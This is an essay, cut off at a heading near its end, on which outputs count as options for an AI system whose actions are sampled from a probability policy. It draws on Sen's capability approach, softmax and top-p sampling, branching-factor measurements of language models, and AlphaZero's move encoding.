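# What counts as an option for an AI system whose actions are sampled from a policy

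## Policies, samples and sets of options

Many AI systems act partly at random. Such a system computes a probability for each thing it could do next and then uses a random number generator to pick one, so it may act differently in the same situation. The language models behind chatbots and coding agents usually work this way. This raises two questions. Which of the possible outputs are options for the system, in the sense in which a person who can stay or leave has two options? And if a random number determines the output, did the system choose it?

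The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to reach goals from experience. *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2024), a set of notes for a Stanford course, describes an agent and an environment that interact through an interface. An "agent" here is any algorithm that receives observations and produces actions, whether or not it has anything like a mind. At each step the agent has a history, the record of its past actions and observations, and it produces one action from a finite set A. This set, called the action space, contains every action the interface can express, however unlikely. In one example, an arcade machine has a joystick with five positions (up, down, left, right, stationary) and two buttons that can each be up or down, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 actions.

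A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each action a probability after each history. The expression π(a|h) stands for the probability of action a after history h, and for any one history the probabilities add up to 1. The draw is the single action sampled from these probabilities. Suppose that at some moment in a game the policy gives 0.7 to "left, no buttons", 0.3 to "left, first button" and zero to everything else. The action space still has twenty members, but the support, the set of actions with π(a|h) > 0, has two. A policy may also put all its probability on one action, in which case the draw is always that action.

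A policy π gives the probabilities of an agent's actions without describing how the agent chooses them. Van Roy points out that two programs with the same probabilities are interchangeable with respect to the environment. One might weigh considerations for and against each action while the other looks up the probabilities in a table. So π alone can't establish whether an agent could have done otherwise, except in the sense that another action had a probability above zero.

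Van Roy also classifies unpredictability by its source. Some comes from the environment, such as the result of a coin toss, and some is "algorithmic", meaning that the agent generates random numbers and acts on them. This randomness can enter at an early stage of the decision. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent choosing between two coins of unknown bias draws a random guess at each coin's bias, based on the tosses so far, and then takes the coin with the higher guess.

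The obvious unit of action for a chatbot is the message, and a length limit makes the set of possible messages finite. A language model builds each message in smaller steps. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, draws one, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a marker that ends the reply. Settings such as temperature and truncation alter the probabilities before each draw. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of each draw. If three successive words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the end marker then follows with certainty, the reply has probability 0.36.

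### Why unused alternatives might matter

Economists have mostly treated the options an agent did not take as irrelevant once the agent has acted. A shopper's budget set holds every bundle of goods the shopper can afford, but in standard theory the set is worth only as much as the one bundle the shopper picks. By this measure, the shopper would be just as well off if no other bundle were available. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, called this a "no-nonsense" view of freedom and argued that it leaves something out.

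Two years earlier, *The Standard of Living* (1985) had drawn the distinction Sen needed between a functioning, which is something a person has achieved, and a capability, which is the power to achieve it. Functionings are doings and beings, such as getting to work or being well nourished. A person's capability set holds the combinations of functionings that the person is really able to achieve. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a commuter who takes the bus but could have walked or cycled. Riding the bus is the functioning, and the capability set also includes walking and cycling. Owning a bicycle is not enough to put cycling in the set, since a person without legs may own one but be unable to ride it.

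Sen imagined someone who can live in style A, B, C or D and chooses A. If B, C and D then become unavailable, the person goes on living just as before, but Sen thought it "not absurd" to say that their living standard has dropped a little. His example about hunger is stronger. A poor woman starves because she has no food, and a religious man starves because he is fasting. Their bodies may be in the same state, but he is doing something she cannot do, because fasting requires having food to refuse.

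In the 1987 lecture, Sen expressed this idea by writing x/S for choosing x from the set S. If S shrinks to a smaller set T that still contains x, the person may still do x, but x/S has become x/T, which Sen treated as a different achievement, a "refined" functioning. This can conflict with a common axiom of rational choice, which requires that someone who picks x from a set also pick x from any subset that contains it. Sen imagined preferring *The Times* to every other newspaper, but no longer choosing it once the government banned the rest.

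Freedom in this sense depends on how good the alternatives are, not just how many there are. If x is better than y, and y is better than z, then Sen ranked a choice between x and z above a choice between y and z, though each set has two members. The alternatives also have to be real. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) describes a citizen who has the formal freedom to vote, because the law allows it, but lacks the real freedom because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and the citizen has no transport.

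Sen was writing about people, whose options are determined by familiar facts such as their money, food, roads, laws and physical condition. It is much less clear which facts determine the options of a system that acts by sampling. No one can say whether such a system lost something when an unused alternative disappeared until they have established which alternatives it had.

A more basic doubt is whether a computer system has a life that can go well or badly at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing language agents may. These are programs that wrap a language model in a larger structure with written records of observations, goals and plans. In one simulated town, such an agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. They argue that such an agent has desires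 on most leading theories of desire, and that it can also have wellbeing if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. They reject some philosophers' view that wellbeing requires consciousness. They are more doubtful about a bare language model, which may not have desires stable enough to count as an agent, and they call their arguments inconclusive.

Whether AI systems are agents is also disputed. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List sees good reasons to view many of them as agents with beliefs and desires. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that his framework is structurally ambiguous. But we can still ask, if a system that samples its actions is an agent or has a welfare, which options does it have?

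### A reference for a careless worker

A manager tells an AI assistant that a worker is careless, then asks it to write that worker a glowing reference. The probability is 0.60 that the assistant complies, 0.30 that it declines, 0.09 that it writes a candid letter mentioning the carelessness, and 0.01 that it produces nonsense. Each figure is a sum over many texts, since each kind of reply can be worded in many ways. In this simplified case, every other kind of reply has probability zero. Suppose also that the assistant, on reflection, would stand by only the refusal and the candid letter.

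On the support view, an output is an option if the policy gives it a probability above zero, so the assistant has four options, counting by kind of reply. On the action-space view, the options are all the messages that the interface allows. An interface that takes up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 allows more than 10^2000 messages, including some that this assistant never sends, such as a warning to the next employer. On the endorsement view, the options are only the outputs the assistant would stand by on reflection, which leaves two and excludes the most likely reply. On the distribution view, the options are different sets of probabilities over the replies, and the assistant chooses the set 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 rather than any single reply.

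Sen's example of vanishing life styles is a useful test here. Suppose the developers retrain the assistant so that the probability of the candid letter falls to zero and the other three probabilities rise in proportion, bringing compliance to about 0.66. When the assistant complies, the manager sees no difference. Whether the assistant now has fewer options depends on which view of options one takes.

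| View | Options before retraining | Options after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Glowing letter, refusal, candid letter, nonsense | Glowing letter, refusal, nonsense |
| Action-space | Every message the interface allows | The same |
| Endorsement | Refusal, candid letter | Refusal alone, or still both |

The last entry is uncertain because reflection can only sort an existing list of options, so someone who holds the endorsement view must still say whether that list is the policy's support or the whole action space. That choice did not affect the count in the original example, but it does after the retraining.

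The support view has the advantage of tying options to what can actually happen with this system, but it treats probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01 alike, so the nonsense is as much an option as the refusal. The nonsense can be worthless and still be an option. Sen's footnote on x, y and z distinguishes whether a set contains an alternative from how much that alternative adds to the set's value, so a set can contain a bad alternative without being much better for it.

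A probability threshold might be more useful. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. Success is practically impossible below a tiny bound, ε. Above a higher bound, δ, the model has a reliable capability rather than an occasional lucky guess, and results vary widely between the two bounds. For the reference letter, a δ of 0.05 would exclude the nonsense but keep the candid letter, while a δ of 0.10 would exclude both, and nothing about the assistant gives a reason to choose one figure over the other.

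Frequency is also a doubtful measure. The figure 0.09 is how often the candid letter comes out, which is different from how well the assistant would do if it set about writing one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account by Harding and Sharadin on which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that test, the assistant may be fully able to write a candid letter even if it sends one only one time in eleven. The difficulty is then to say what "tried" means for a system whose every output is sampled.

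Ordinary talk about character gives the action-space view some support. A kind man would never insult his grandmother, but most people would still say that he could. If a probability of zero can reflect a settled disposition in the same way, then some actions with probability zero should still count as options. But the interface also allows a message containing next week's winning lottery numbers, and nobody would conclude that the assistant could tell the manager those numbers. Being permitted to send a message seems much like the position of the voter who has a legal right to vote but no transport to the polls.

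The endorsement view resembles an idea in Sen's own work. He often described capabilities as freedoms to achieve what people "have reason to value", which on one reading listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy means what they would value after proper reflection. Other writers on capabilities want a neutral definition that keeps bad doings in the capability set. Their example is a study of domestic violence, which has to count a husband's ability to be violent as a real ability. Similarly, one could object to the endorsement view that an assistant that writes the glowing letter six times in ten can surely write it. A defender has to reply that an output is an option only if the system could stand behind it as well as produce it.

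### The list and the draw

People who agree on which options a system has may still disagree about whether sampling one of them counts as choosing it. A diner with a menu of four dishes might roll a four-sided die and eat whatever comes up. If the die picks the lentils, all four dishes were clearly options, but whether the diner chose the lentils may depend on whether the roll was the diner's own idea, or on whether the diner would have sent the lentils back. Two people may also agree that a draw can be a choice and still disagree about whether the nonsense was ever one of the assistant's options.

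List treats alternatives and control as separate conditions for free will. The bearer of free will must be an agent that acts on beliefs and desires, it must have alternative possibilities, and it must have control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A system could have several alternatives but lack control if a random number determined which one it took. Sen's x/S likewise includes both a set and the act of choosing from it. Sen wrote that "doing x and choosing to do x are, in general, not equivalent." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may achieve a functioning by chance.

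In the reference case, the generator produces a number between 0 and 1. The assistant writes the glowing letter if the number is below 0.60, declines from 0.60 up to 0.90, writes the candid letter from 0.90 up to 0.99, and produces nonsense above that. Suppose the number is 0.72, so the assistant declines. Given the same request and policy, it would have written the glowing letter if the number had been 0.41, which is why some philosophers would attribute the refusal to luck. In Van Roy's terms, the uncertainty is algorithmic, because the number arose on the assistant's side of the interface. That cannot be enough to make the refusal a choice, since a hiccup also arises inside the person who has it. Someone who thinks the assistant chose to refuse has to point to something more, for instance that its reasons determined the width of the interval containing 0.72.

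## A language model drawing its next word

Suppose a language model has the text "She goes to work by" and has to add one word. To keep the sums short, let its vocabulary contain only "train", "bus", "ferry" and "cathedral". The network, which is the large fixed calculation that training produces, gives each word a score. Here the scores are 3, 2, 0 and −4. The program then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

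p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of word i, T is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the words. At temperature 1 the exponentials of the four scores are 20.09, 7.39, 1 and 0.018, which add up to 28.49. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 and 0.0006.

A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps, and a temperature of 2 halves every score, which narrows them.

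| Word | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 3 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.538 |
| bus | 2 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.326 |
| ferry | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.120 |
| cathedral | −4 | 0.0000007 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

The ranking of the words stays the same, but "cathedral" goes from about one draw in 1.4 million to one in 62.

These probabilities are all positive, because the exponential of any number is positive. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) gives this as a reason why sampling straight from a model can produce incoherent text, since softmax gives some probability even to words that make no sense in the context. Every message that fits within the length limit therefore has a positive probability too, so the support is the whole action space and the support view no longer differs from the action-space view. The retrained assistant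 that never wrote a candid reference was an idealisation. Training can make such a letter as rare as one likes, but with softmax alone its probability reaches zero only if the computer rounds it down.

Operators often remove the unlikely words before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number, k, of the most probable words. Top-p sampling, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), keeps the smallest group of most probable words whose probabilities together reach a chosen figure p. The size of this group varies with the context, and Holtzman and colleagues found that it tended to range from one word to about a thousand.

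With p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, "train" has a probability of 0.705, which is less than p, so the program adds "bus" and reaches a total of 0.964. It stops there and sets "ferry" and "cathedral" to exactly zero, which shrinks the support from four words to two. It then divides the two remaining probabilities by 0.964, giving "train" 0.731 and "bus" 0.269.

If the program applies the temperature before truncating, then at temperature 2 "train" and "bus" have a combined probability of only 0.864, so "ferry" stays in and the support has three words. If it truncates first, "ferry" is removed and the support has two words at any temperature. With p at 0.7 and the temperature at 1, only "train" is left. The same network, given the same sentence, can therefore have a support of one, two, three or four words, depending on a few settings the operator controls.

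An operator may be able to add or remove a system's options by changing a number in a settings file. A prisoner loses the option of leaving when a guard locks the door, although nothing about the prisoner has changed, and truncation could remove options in the same way. It is harder to decide whether the options belong to the network alone or to the deployed system, which is the network together with its sampling program. The network gives "ferry" a score of 0 whatever the settings, so the network's support is always four words. The deployed system's support is whatever words the settings leave. The deployed system is probably the better candidate, since a policy is supposed to give the probabilities of what actually comes out, but then two copies of one network can have different options because their operators prefer different settings.

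There is also a technical reason not to rely too heavily on the network's smallest probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) proved that discarding words below some probability threshold can guarantee that every word the program draws has a "true" probability above zero, meaning its probability in the language the model is imitating. On this account, the 0.0006 for "cathedral" might be an error, and truncation would remove an option that was never real. This may not help the support view, though, because the true probability describes what people would write, and the untruncated model does write "cathedral" about once in 1,600 draws.

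### Counting alternatives by entropy

Entropy, a measure of how uncertain a draw is, gives a graded count of the alternatives, in which "cathedral" weighs far less than "train":

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

The exponential of H is the effective number of alternatives. It is exactly n if n words are equally likely, and it falls towards 1 as one word's probability approaches 1. For the four words at temperature 1, the terms of the sum are about 0.246, 0.350, 0.118 and 0.005, which add up to 0.719. Since exp(0.719) is about 2.1, the draw is about as uncertain as a fair choice between two words. The effective number is about 1.5 at temperature 0.5 and about 2.8 at temperature 2, although the support without truncation has four words each time. In *The nature and measurement of freedom*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1996) proposed entropy as a measure of how free an election or a market is.

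Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, applied this count to whole answers. They take the entropy of the complete answer, divide it by the number of steps N, and take the exponential:

B = exp(H(answer) / N)

B is the branching factor, the average effective number of next tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model draws. A branching factor of 2 over ten steps means that the model's answers are as varied as if each came from ten fair choices between two tokens, which would give 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely answers.

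The average branching factor may not show where the choices occur. In an example from the same paper, one system draws two tokens, each from two equally likely ones. Another draws its first token from four equally likely ones, and that token determines the second. Both systems can produce four answers and have a branching factor of 2, but after one token the first system still has two possible next tokens, while the second has only one.

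Yang and colleagues mainly measured Llama 2 and Llama 3, open model families that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with aligned models, which are further trained to be helpful assistants. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing on a topic without using banned words, and continuing strings of random tokens. For each prompt they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9 and averaged the entropy over the steps. For long answers they instead averaged the negative logarithm of each drawn token's probability, which is easier to compute. They show that this average approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer.

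The aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. At the start of an answer, the branching factor could fall from about 12, equivalent to a dozen equally likely openings, to about 1.2, which made the opening nearly fixed. Alignment training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. The absolute figures are lower bounds because a limited number of samples misses some rare continuations, but this should affect the ratios less.

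A low branching factor also reduces the effect of the operator's settings. On a set of science and mathematics questions, the 70-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3 scored 78.0% at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, and 63.5% at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. The aligned version's score fell only from 78.5% to 75.9% with the same change in settings. So the four-word example, where the settings matter a lot, represents a base model better than a chatbot.

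Branching factors usually fell further as an answer went on, in both base and aligned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones, the branching factor jumped and then generally declined again. Surprising news had a similar effect. In one test, a model directing a search drone towards a room was told either that all was well or that smoke had filled the room. Across several such scenarios, models had a larger number of plausible continuations after bad news than after good news, although the difference was small for the most heavily aligned models.

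They also took a small reasoning model's answers to exam questions, kept the first 25 or the first 200 tokens, and drew a new continuation from that point. Accuracy dropped in both cases, and they report a sharp drop at 200 tokens. They conclude that the model becomes committed to one path and that late departures from it tend to go wrong.

This result is hard to interpret. If the first part of an answer and its new continuation both come from the same policy with the same settings, the spliced answers have exactly the same distribution as uninterrupted ones, so their average accuracy should differ only by sampling noise. Some other difference must be causing the drop, perhaps different sampling settings or a baseline that pools several answers. The resampling test is therefore weak evidence that alternatives become worse late in an answer, though the falling branching factor is good evidence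 that they become rarer.

### Fewer options or firmer preferences

A model that writes "train" with probability 0.99 and "bus" with probability 0.01 has an effective number of alternatives of about 1.06. We can't tell from this figure whether the model is like a commuter who likes the train or one who has no other way to get to work. Those two commuters can have the same travel record, just as Sen's fasting man and starving woman can be equally hungry.

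Entropy also doesn't measure how different the alternatives are. Yang and colleagues imagine a model that gives probability 0.5 to each of two near-synonyms, with the text continuing in almost the same way after either. Its effective number for that step is 2, although the draw makes no important difference. Another model gives 0.99 to one word and 0.01 to a word that leads to a very different text. Its effective number is close to 1, even though the rare word is a substantial alternative. Sen's point about the quality of alternatives applies here too.

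Some evidence suggests that alignment training mostly redirects a model and leaves the alternatives in place. Yang and colleagues had a large base model write answers, and a small aligned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's most probable one had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. They suggest that the base model already contained the narrow paths and that alignment training steers it towards them with typical opening words such as "Sure". If they are right, the aligned model may still contain the wider paths too. But the experiment shows only that a base model's branching factor can be lowered, and it provides little evidence about whether an aligned model's could rise again.

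Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 through successive stages of training. They found that the loss of variety is in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and does not come from the format in which the model writes out its reasoning. The effect of the same training method on variety also depended on the data. So the narrowing differs from truncation, which an operator can undo by changing a setting. But preferences would presumably be in the weights too, so finding the change there does not show what kind of change it is.

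A better test is to ask the model for the alternative. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a model's default, which is what it does when nobody specifies a point of view, from its steerability, which is how well it can adopt a view when told to. In principle, a model could favour one view by default and still be fully steerable, which would look a lot like having a firm preference while still having other options.

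In one study, researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. There were six scales, and separate copies of each model learned to favour opposite ends of each scale. With the simplest training method, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions. Before training, they had been good at following instructions to take either side, but they became steadily harder to steer and eventually gave the favoured answer whichever side the instruction named.

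Dierking and colleagues then tested whether these were "can't" or "won't" failures. They showed a model both answers and asked which one expressed the view in question. A failure counted as a "won't" if the model could identify the right answer but still gave the other when instructed to express that view, and as a "can't" if it could not identify it. Most were "can't" failures. The ability to recognise the opposing answer declined at much the same rate as the ability to give it.

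In their last step, they took the fully trained versions of Llama 3.1, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, and gave them a little more training on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. The models therefore behaved much the same on neutral questions before and after the extra training, but could take the opposing side on request only afterward. A count of alternatives based on neutral questions would miss that difference. They acknowledge that the recovery may partly reflect the similar wording of the recognition and steerability questions.

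For these models, the narrowing was partly preference and partly a loss of options. The loss may be smaller than the multiple-choice results suggest, because some versions that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

The support view has trouble registering any of this. Dierking and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result of training on rewards, in which a response y to a prompt x has a probability proportional to

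π_base(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y))

Here π_base is the original policy, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favours reward. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns one more unit of reward. The odds in its favour become e^β to 1, or about 148 to 1 when β is 5 and 22,000 to 1 when β is 10. The other answer's probability never reaches zero, so on the support view, without truncation, the model keeps all its options however large β is.

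### The safe and its code

Suppose a model has one chance to open a safe with a six-digit code that it doesn't know. It prints six digits, giving each digit a probability of one in ten at each step. (Real models asked for a random number are often less even than this.) Every code, including the right one, has a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million. On the support view, printing the right code is one of the model's options, and since the right code opens the safe, so is opening the safe, even though the model clearly can't open it at will.

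The limit to one chance matters because a model that could try all million codes in turn would have a method that was bound to work, and so would be able to open the safe.

The objection from luck goes back to the philosopher Anthony Kenny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities, Kenny argued in 1975 that ability can't be a kind of possibility, because two rules that hold for possibility don't hold for ability. The first rule is that whatever happens is possible. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. The second rule is that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. In Kenny's example, someone drawing from a face-down pack of cards can pick a card that is red or black on request, but can't pick a red one on request or a black one on request.

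Positive probability obeys both rules. Anything a model prints had a probability above zero, and if "A or B" has a positive probability, at least one of the two does. So if having an option requires the kind of ability Kenny had in mind, the support view is wrong. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, imagines a dartboard divided into a million tiny regions. A poor player who never misses the board is certain to hit one of them. But if the player said before the throw that there is a particular region they can hit, the claim would not be believable. The model with its million codes is in much the same position.

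One defence is that people ordinarily count lucky successes as evidence of ability more readily than Kenny did. Boylan notes that once a player has hit the bullseye, it is hard to deny that they were able to hit it on that throw, and that "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd. He still concludes that success does not strictly entail ability. Santorio, in *Ability modals as causal modals*, observes that we may say a first-time player "can" hit the bullseye, since beginners are sometimes lucky, but not that she "is able to".

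Schwarz (2020) argues in *Ability and possibility* that "can" has two readings, and his main example also involves a safe. Maisy doesn't know the combination, but she can dial any number, including the right one. On the weaker reading, she can open the safe because she can do something that would open it. On the stronger reading, she can't, because opening it by accident doesn't count.

A model's support is a set of texts, so it doesn't show whether the model could produce a given text as a copy, as a guess or as something it knows. Suppose a code is 482913. If a user dictates those digits and asks for a copy, the model will print them almost every time. If the user asks "What is the code?" without giving it, the model can print them as the answer only by luck. The text is the same in both cases, and the support contains it once.

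A defender of the support view could reply that options differ from abilities. As Schwarz reports, the philosopher John Maier holds that whatever an agent does was one of its options, even if it succeeded by luck. Maier treats an ability as a pattern of options, so one lucky success would show an option without showing an ability. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of what made options interesting. If taking an option has to be up to the agent, then opening the safe is not an option for a model that can only guess.

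The other reply is to bring back the probability threshold, which handles Kenny's examples surprisingly well. Suppose an outcome is an option only if its probability is at least 0.6. Then a bullseye that the player hits one time in a hundred is not an option, even on the throw that hits. "Red or black" has a probability of 1 and meets the threshold, but red and black have 0.5 each and don't, which is the pattern Kenny described.

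However, a threshold must be above 0.5 to exclude the red card, and two mutually exclusive outcomes can't both have a probability above 0.5, so no system could have more than one option at a time. In the reference case, the glowing letter, at 0.60, would be the assistant's only option, so it could not refuse. A threshold of 0.05 would make refusal an option, but it would also make picking a red card on request an option. No threshold gets both cases right, which is a worse problem than the threshold being arbitrary.

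Long answers are even harder to handle with a probability threshold. If an aligned model has a branching factor of 1.2, a typical 200-token answer has a probability of about 1.2^−200, or 1.5 × 10^−16, making it nearly seven billion times less likely than the lucky guess at the code. So a threshold that rules out the guess also rules out practically every ordinary answer, unless one first groups answers into kinds and adds up their probabilities, as the reference case did. But then what counts as an option depends mostly on the grouping. "A six-digit number" has a probability of 1, "a number starting with 4" has 0.1, and "the right code" has one in a million, and the probabilities don't determine which of these descriptions to use.

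A model can also have a high probability of success by luck. Suppose it prints 123456 with probability 0.95 whenever someone asks for a code, and the owner of the safe happens to have chosen 123456. The model will almost certainly open the safe, but it has no more information about the code than before, and if the owner changes the code, it will go on printing 123456. Schwarz raises the same problem for the theory that people can do whatever they would do if they tried, by supposing that the right combination happens to be the first one Maisy would try.

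Whether the model can succeed seems to depend on how it would do if the code were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Romy Jaster that, roughly, an agent can do something if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to do it. The model with the habit succeeds for about one in a million of the codes the owner might have chosen. A model that has read the code in a file would succeed nearly every time.

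This proposal also avoids the limit of one option. The assistant might write a candid letter 99 times in 100 when it aims to write one, and refuse 99 times in 100 when it aims to refuse. Both rates can be high because they apply to different situations, so they don't have to add up to 1. The threshold for "high enough" is still vague, but that is a smaller problem than having a threshold that no figure can satisfy.

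The drawback is that the support of a single draw no longer determines the options. We also need to know what the system would do in other situations and what counts as its trying, which was already the difficulty with Harding and Sharadin's test. Dierking and colleagues come close to running such a test when they instruct a model to take one side and then the other, but the aim in their experiments comes from the person who writes the instruction.

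## A chess program and its list of moves

The support view and the action-space view give the same options for a language model that samples with softmax alone, but they can differ for a chess program. The rules of chess forbid most of the moves that the program's output layer can express, and its search may skip many of the moves that the rules allow. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 and described more fully in 2018, is a convenient example. It is old and plays only board games, but DeepMind published enough detail for anyone to count its moves at each stage.

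### From 4,672 moves to one

For each board position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability for every move and a number v that estimates the outcome of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the moves as a grid of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of moving a piece from each, which gives 64 × 73 = 4,672 encoded moves. Fifty-six of the 73 are queen moves (one to seven squares in any of eight directions), eight are knight moves, and nine turn a pawn into a knight, bishop or rook on the last rank.

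More than half of these could never occur in a game. A rook in the corner, for instance, can't move seven squares further towards the edge. Only 1,858 moves stay on the board and, for the special pawn moves, start from the right rank. They consist of 1,456 queen moves, 336 knight moves and 66 pawn moves. At White's first move, 20 are legal, sixteen by pawns and four by knights. The gap between encoded and legal moves depends on the game and the encoding. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a move in Go is the coordinate of a stone. At the start of a Go game, all 362 encoded moves (361 points and a pass) are legal. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list instead of the grid for chess and got almost the same result.

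The program masks illegal moves by removing them and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, as truncation does with unlikely words. Suppose the network gives White's first move a probability of 0.40 for bringing out the king's knight (1. Nf3), 0.32 for pushing the queen's pawn two squares (1. d4), 0.08 for the other eighteen legal moves together, and 0.20 for illegal moves. Masking removes the 0.20 and divides the other probabilities by 0.80, which makes them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

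AlphaZero uses these probabilities to guide a search rather than playing straight from them. The search is made up of many short simulated games. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the network hasn't yet evaluated. It favours moves that have few visits so far, a high probability from the network, and good average values in the positions beyond them. In training, the program ran 800 simulations for each move. Suppose 480 of them begin with 1. d4, 280 with 1. Nf3, 40 with 1. e4 (the king's pawn), and none with the remaining seventeen moves. Dividing by 800 gives a new policy of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, with exactly zero for the other seventeen, so the most probable move is no longer the one the network ranked first.

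In training, the program draws its move from the new policy, so that it tries different lines of play. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits.

| What one counts at White's first move | Number |
|---|---|
| Encoded moves | 4,672 |
| Encoded moves that are legal in some position | 1,858 |
| Legal moves | 20 |
| Moves searched, in the example | 3 |
| Moves with a positive probability in a match | 1 |

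On the support view, AlphaZero has three options in training but only one in a match. This is odd, because the network, the search and the position are the same in both.

AlphaZero varied its play even in matches. In the ten example games that Silver and colleagues published in 2017, it played White in eight, opening with 1. d4 in six and 1. Nf3 in two. The rule for choosing moves in matches involves no random draw, so the variation probably came from the search, which ran against the clock on several processors and may have completed slightly different simulations each time. For some later matches, the designers added a little randomness to the opening moves to avoid duplicate games, because the opponent followed a fixed book of openings. AlphaZero then lost more often, according to the 2018 paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. It would be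 strange to say that the added randomness gave the program more freedom.

### What the program could bring about

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended something close to the action-space view. He proposed determining what one part of a system can do by disconnecting its outputs and imagining that one could send any signals in their place (McCarthy 2000). The part "can" bring about a result if some sequence of signals would produce it. This test ignores what would cause the part to send those signals.

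The answer depends on where we make the cut. McCarthy observed that if we disconnect a person at the joints, we have to say that the person can jump over a building, since some motion of the joints would do it. If we cut at the nerves leading to the muscles, we account for how weak the muscles are, but we have to say that anyone can ride a unicycle. If we cut further in, at an imagined "organ of will", we have to say that someone can't dial the President's private number because they don't know it. McCarthy thought that each of these notions was useful and that nobody should look for a single best one.

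AlphaZero's network has 4,672 possible output signals, but most have no effect on the board, and only 20 remain in the starting position after the mask removes illegal moves. Even counting every legal move as an option is generous. By that standard, the weakest chess program can beat the world champion, because some sequence of legal moves would win.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives a test for options that takes account of the agent's psychology. An agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, but which path a hiker takes at a junction depends on the hiker's state of mind. Schwarz includes a decision in the test because a change in someone's mind can also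 produce results they can't choose. With different beliefs, a person might think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but nobody can adopt that belief at will.

This doesn't require breaking the laws of nature, and Schwarz notes that researchers in artificial intelligence apply decision theory to agents whose behaviour they can predict. One legal move with zero probability in the example is 1. a4, which pushes the rook's pawn two squares. AlphaZero's estimate v works roughly like a belief about how the game will go, and the aim of winning works like a desire. If v were very low after 1. d4, 1. Nf3 and 1. e4, the search would turn to other moves, and if v were high after 1. a4, the program would play it. So 1. a4 passes the test. Its probability is zero because of how the program evaluates positions, which makes it similar to the insult that the kind man would never make.

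The grid includes illegal moves, such as moving White's corner rook one square forward onto White's own pawn. However highly the network rated this move, the mask would still set its probability to zero. No change in what stands in for the program's beliefs and desires would make the program play the move, so the move fails the test.

Schwarz also sets out conditions on a good list of options, including Ability and Cover. Ability requires that the agent can make every option on the list true. Without it, flying might count as a hiker's best option at a junction under decision theory. Cover requires that, for anything the agent can make true, the list include an option that would make it true if chosen. A list of the hiker's options that included only the left-hand path would violate Cover. For White's first move, the list of twenty legal moves satisfies both conditions, whereas a list of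 all 4,672 encoded moves violates Ability and a list of only the three searched moves violates Cover.

### Some trouble with the test

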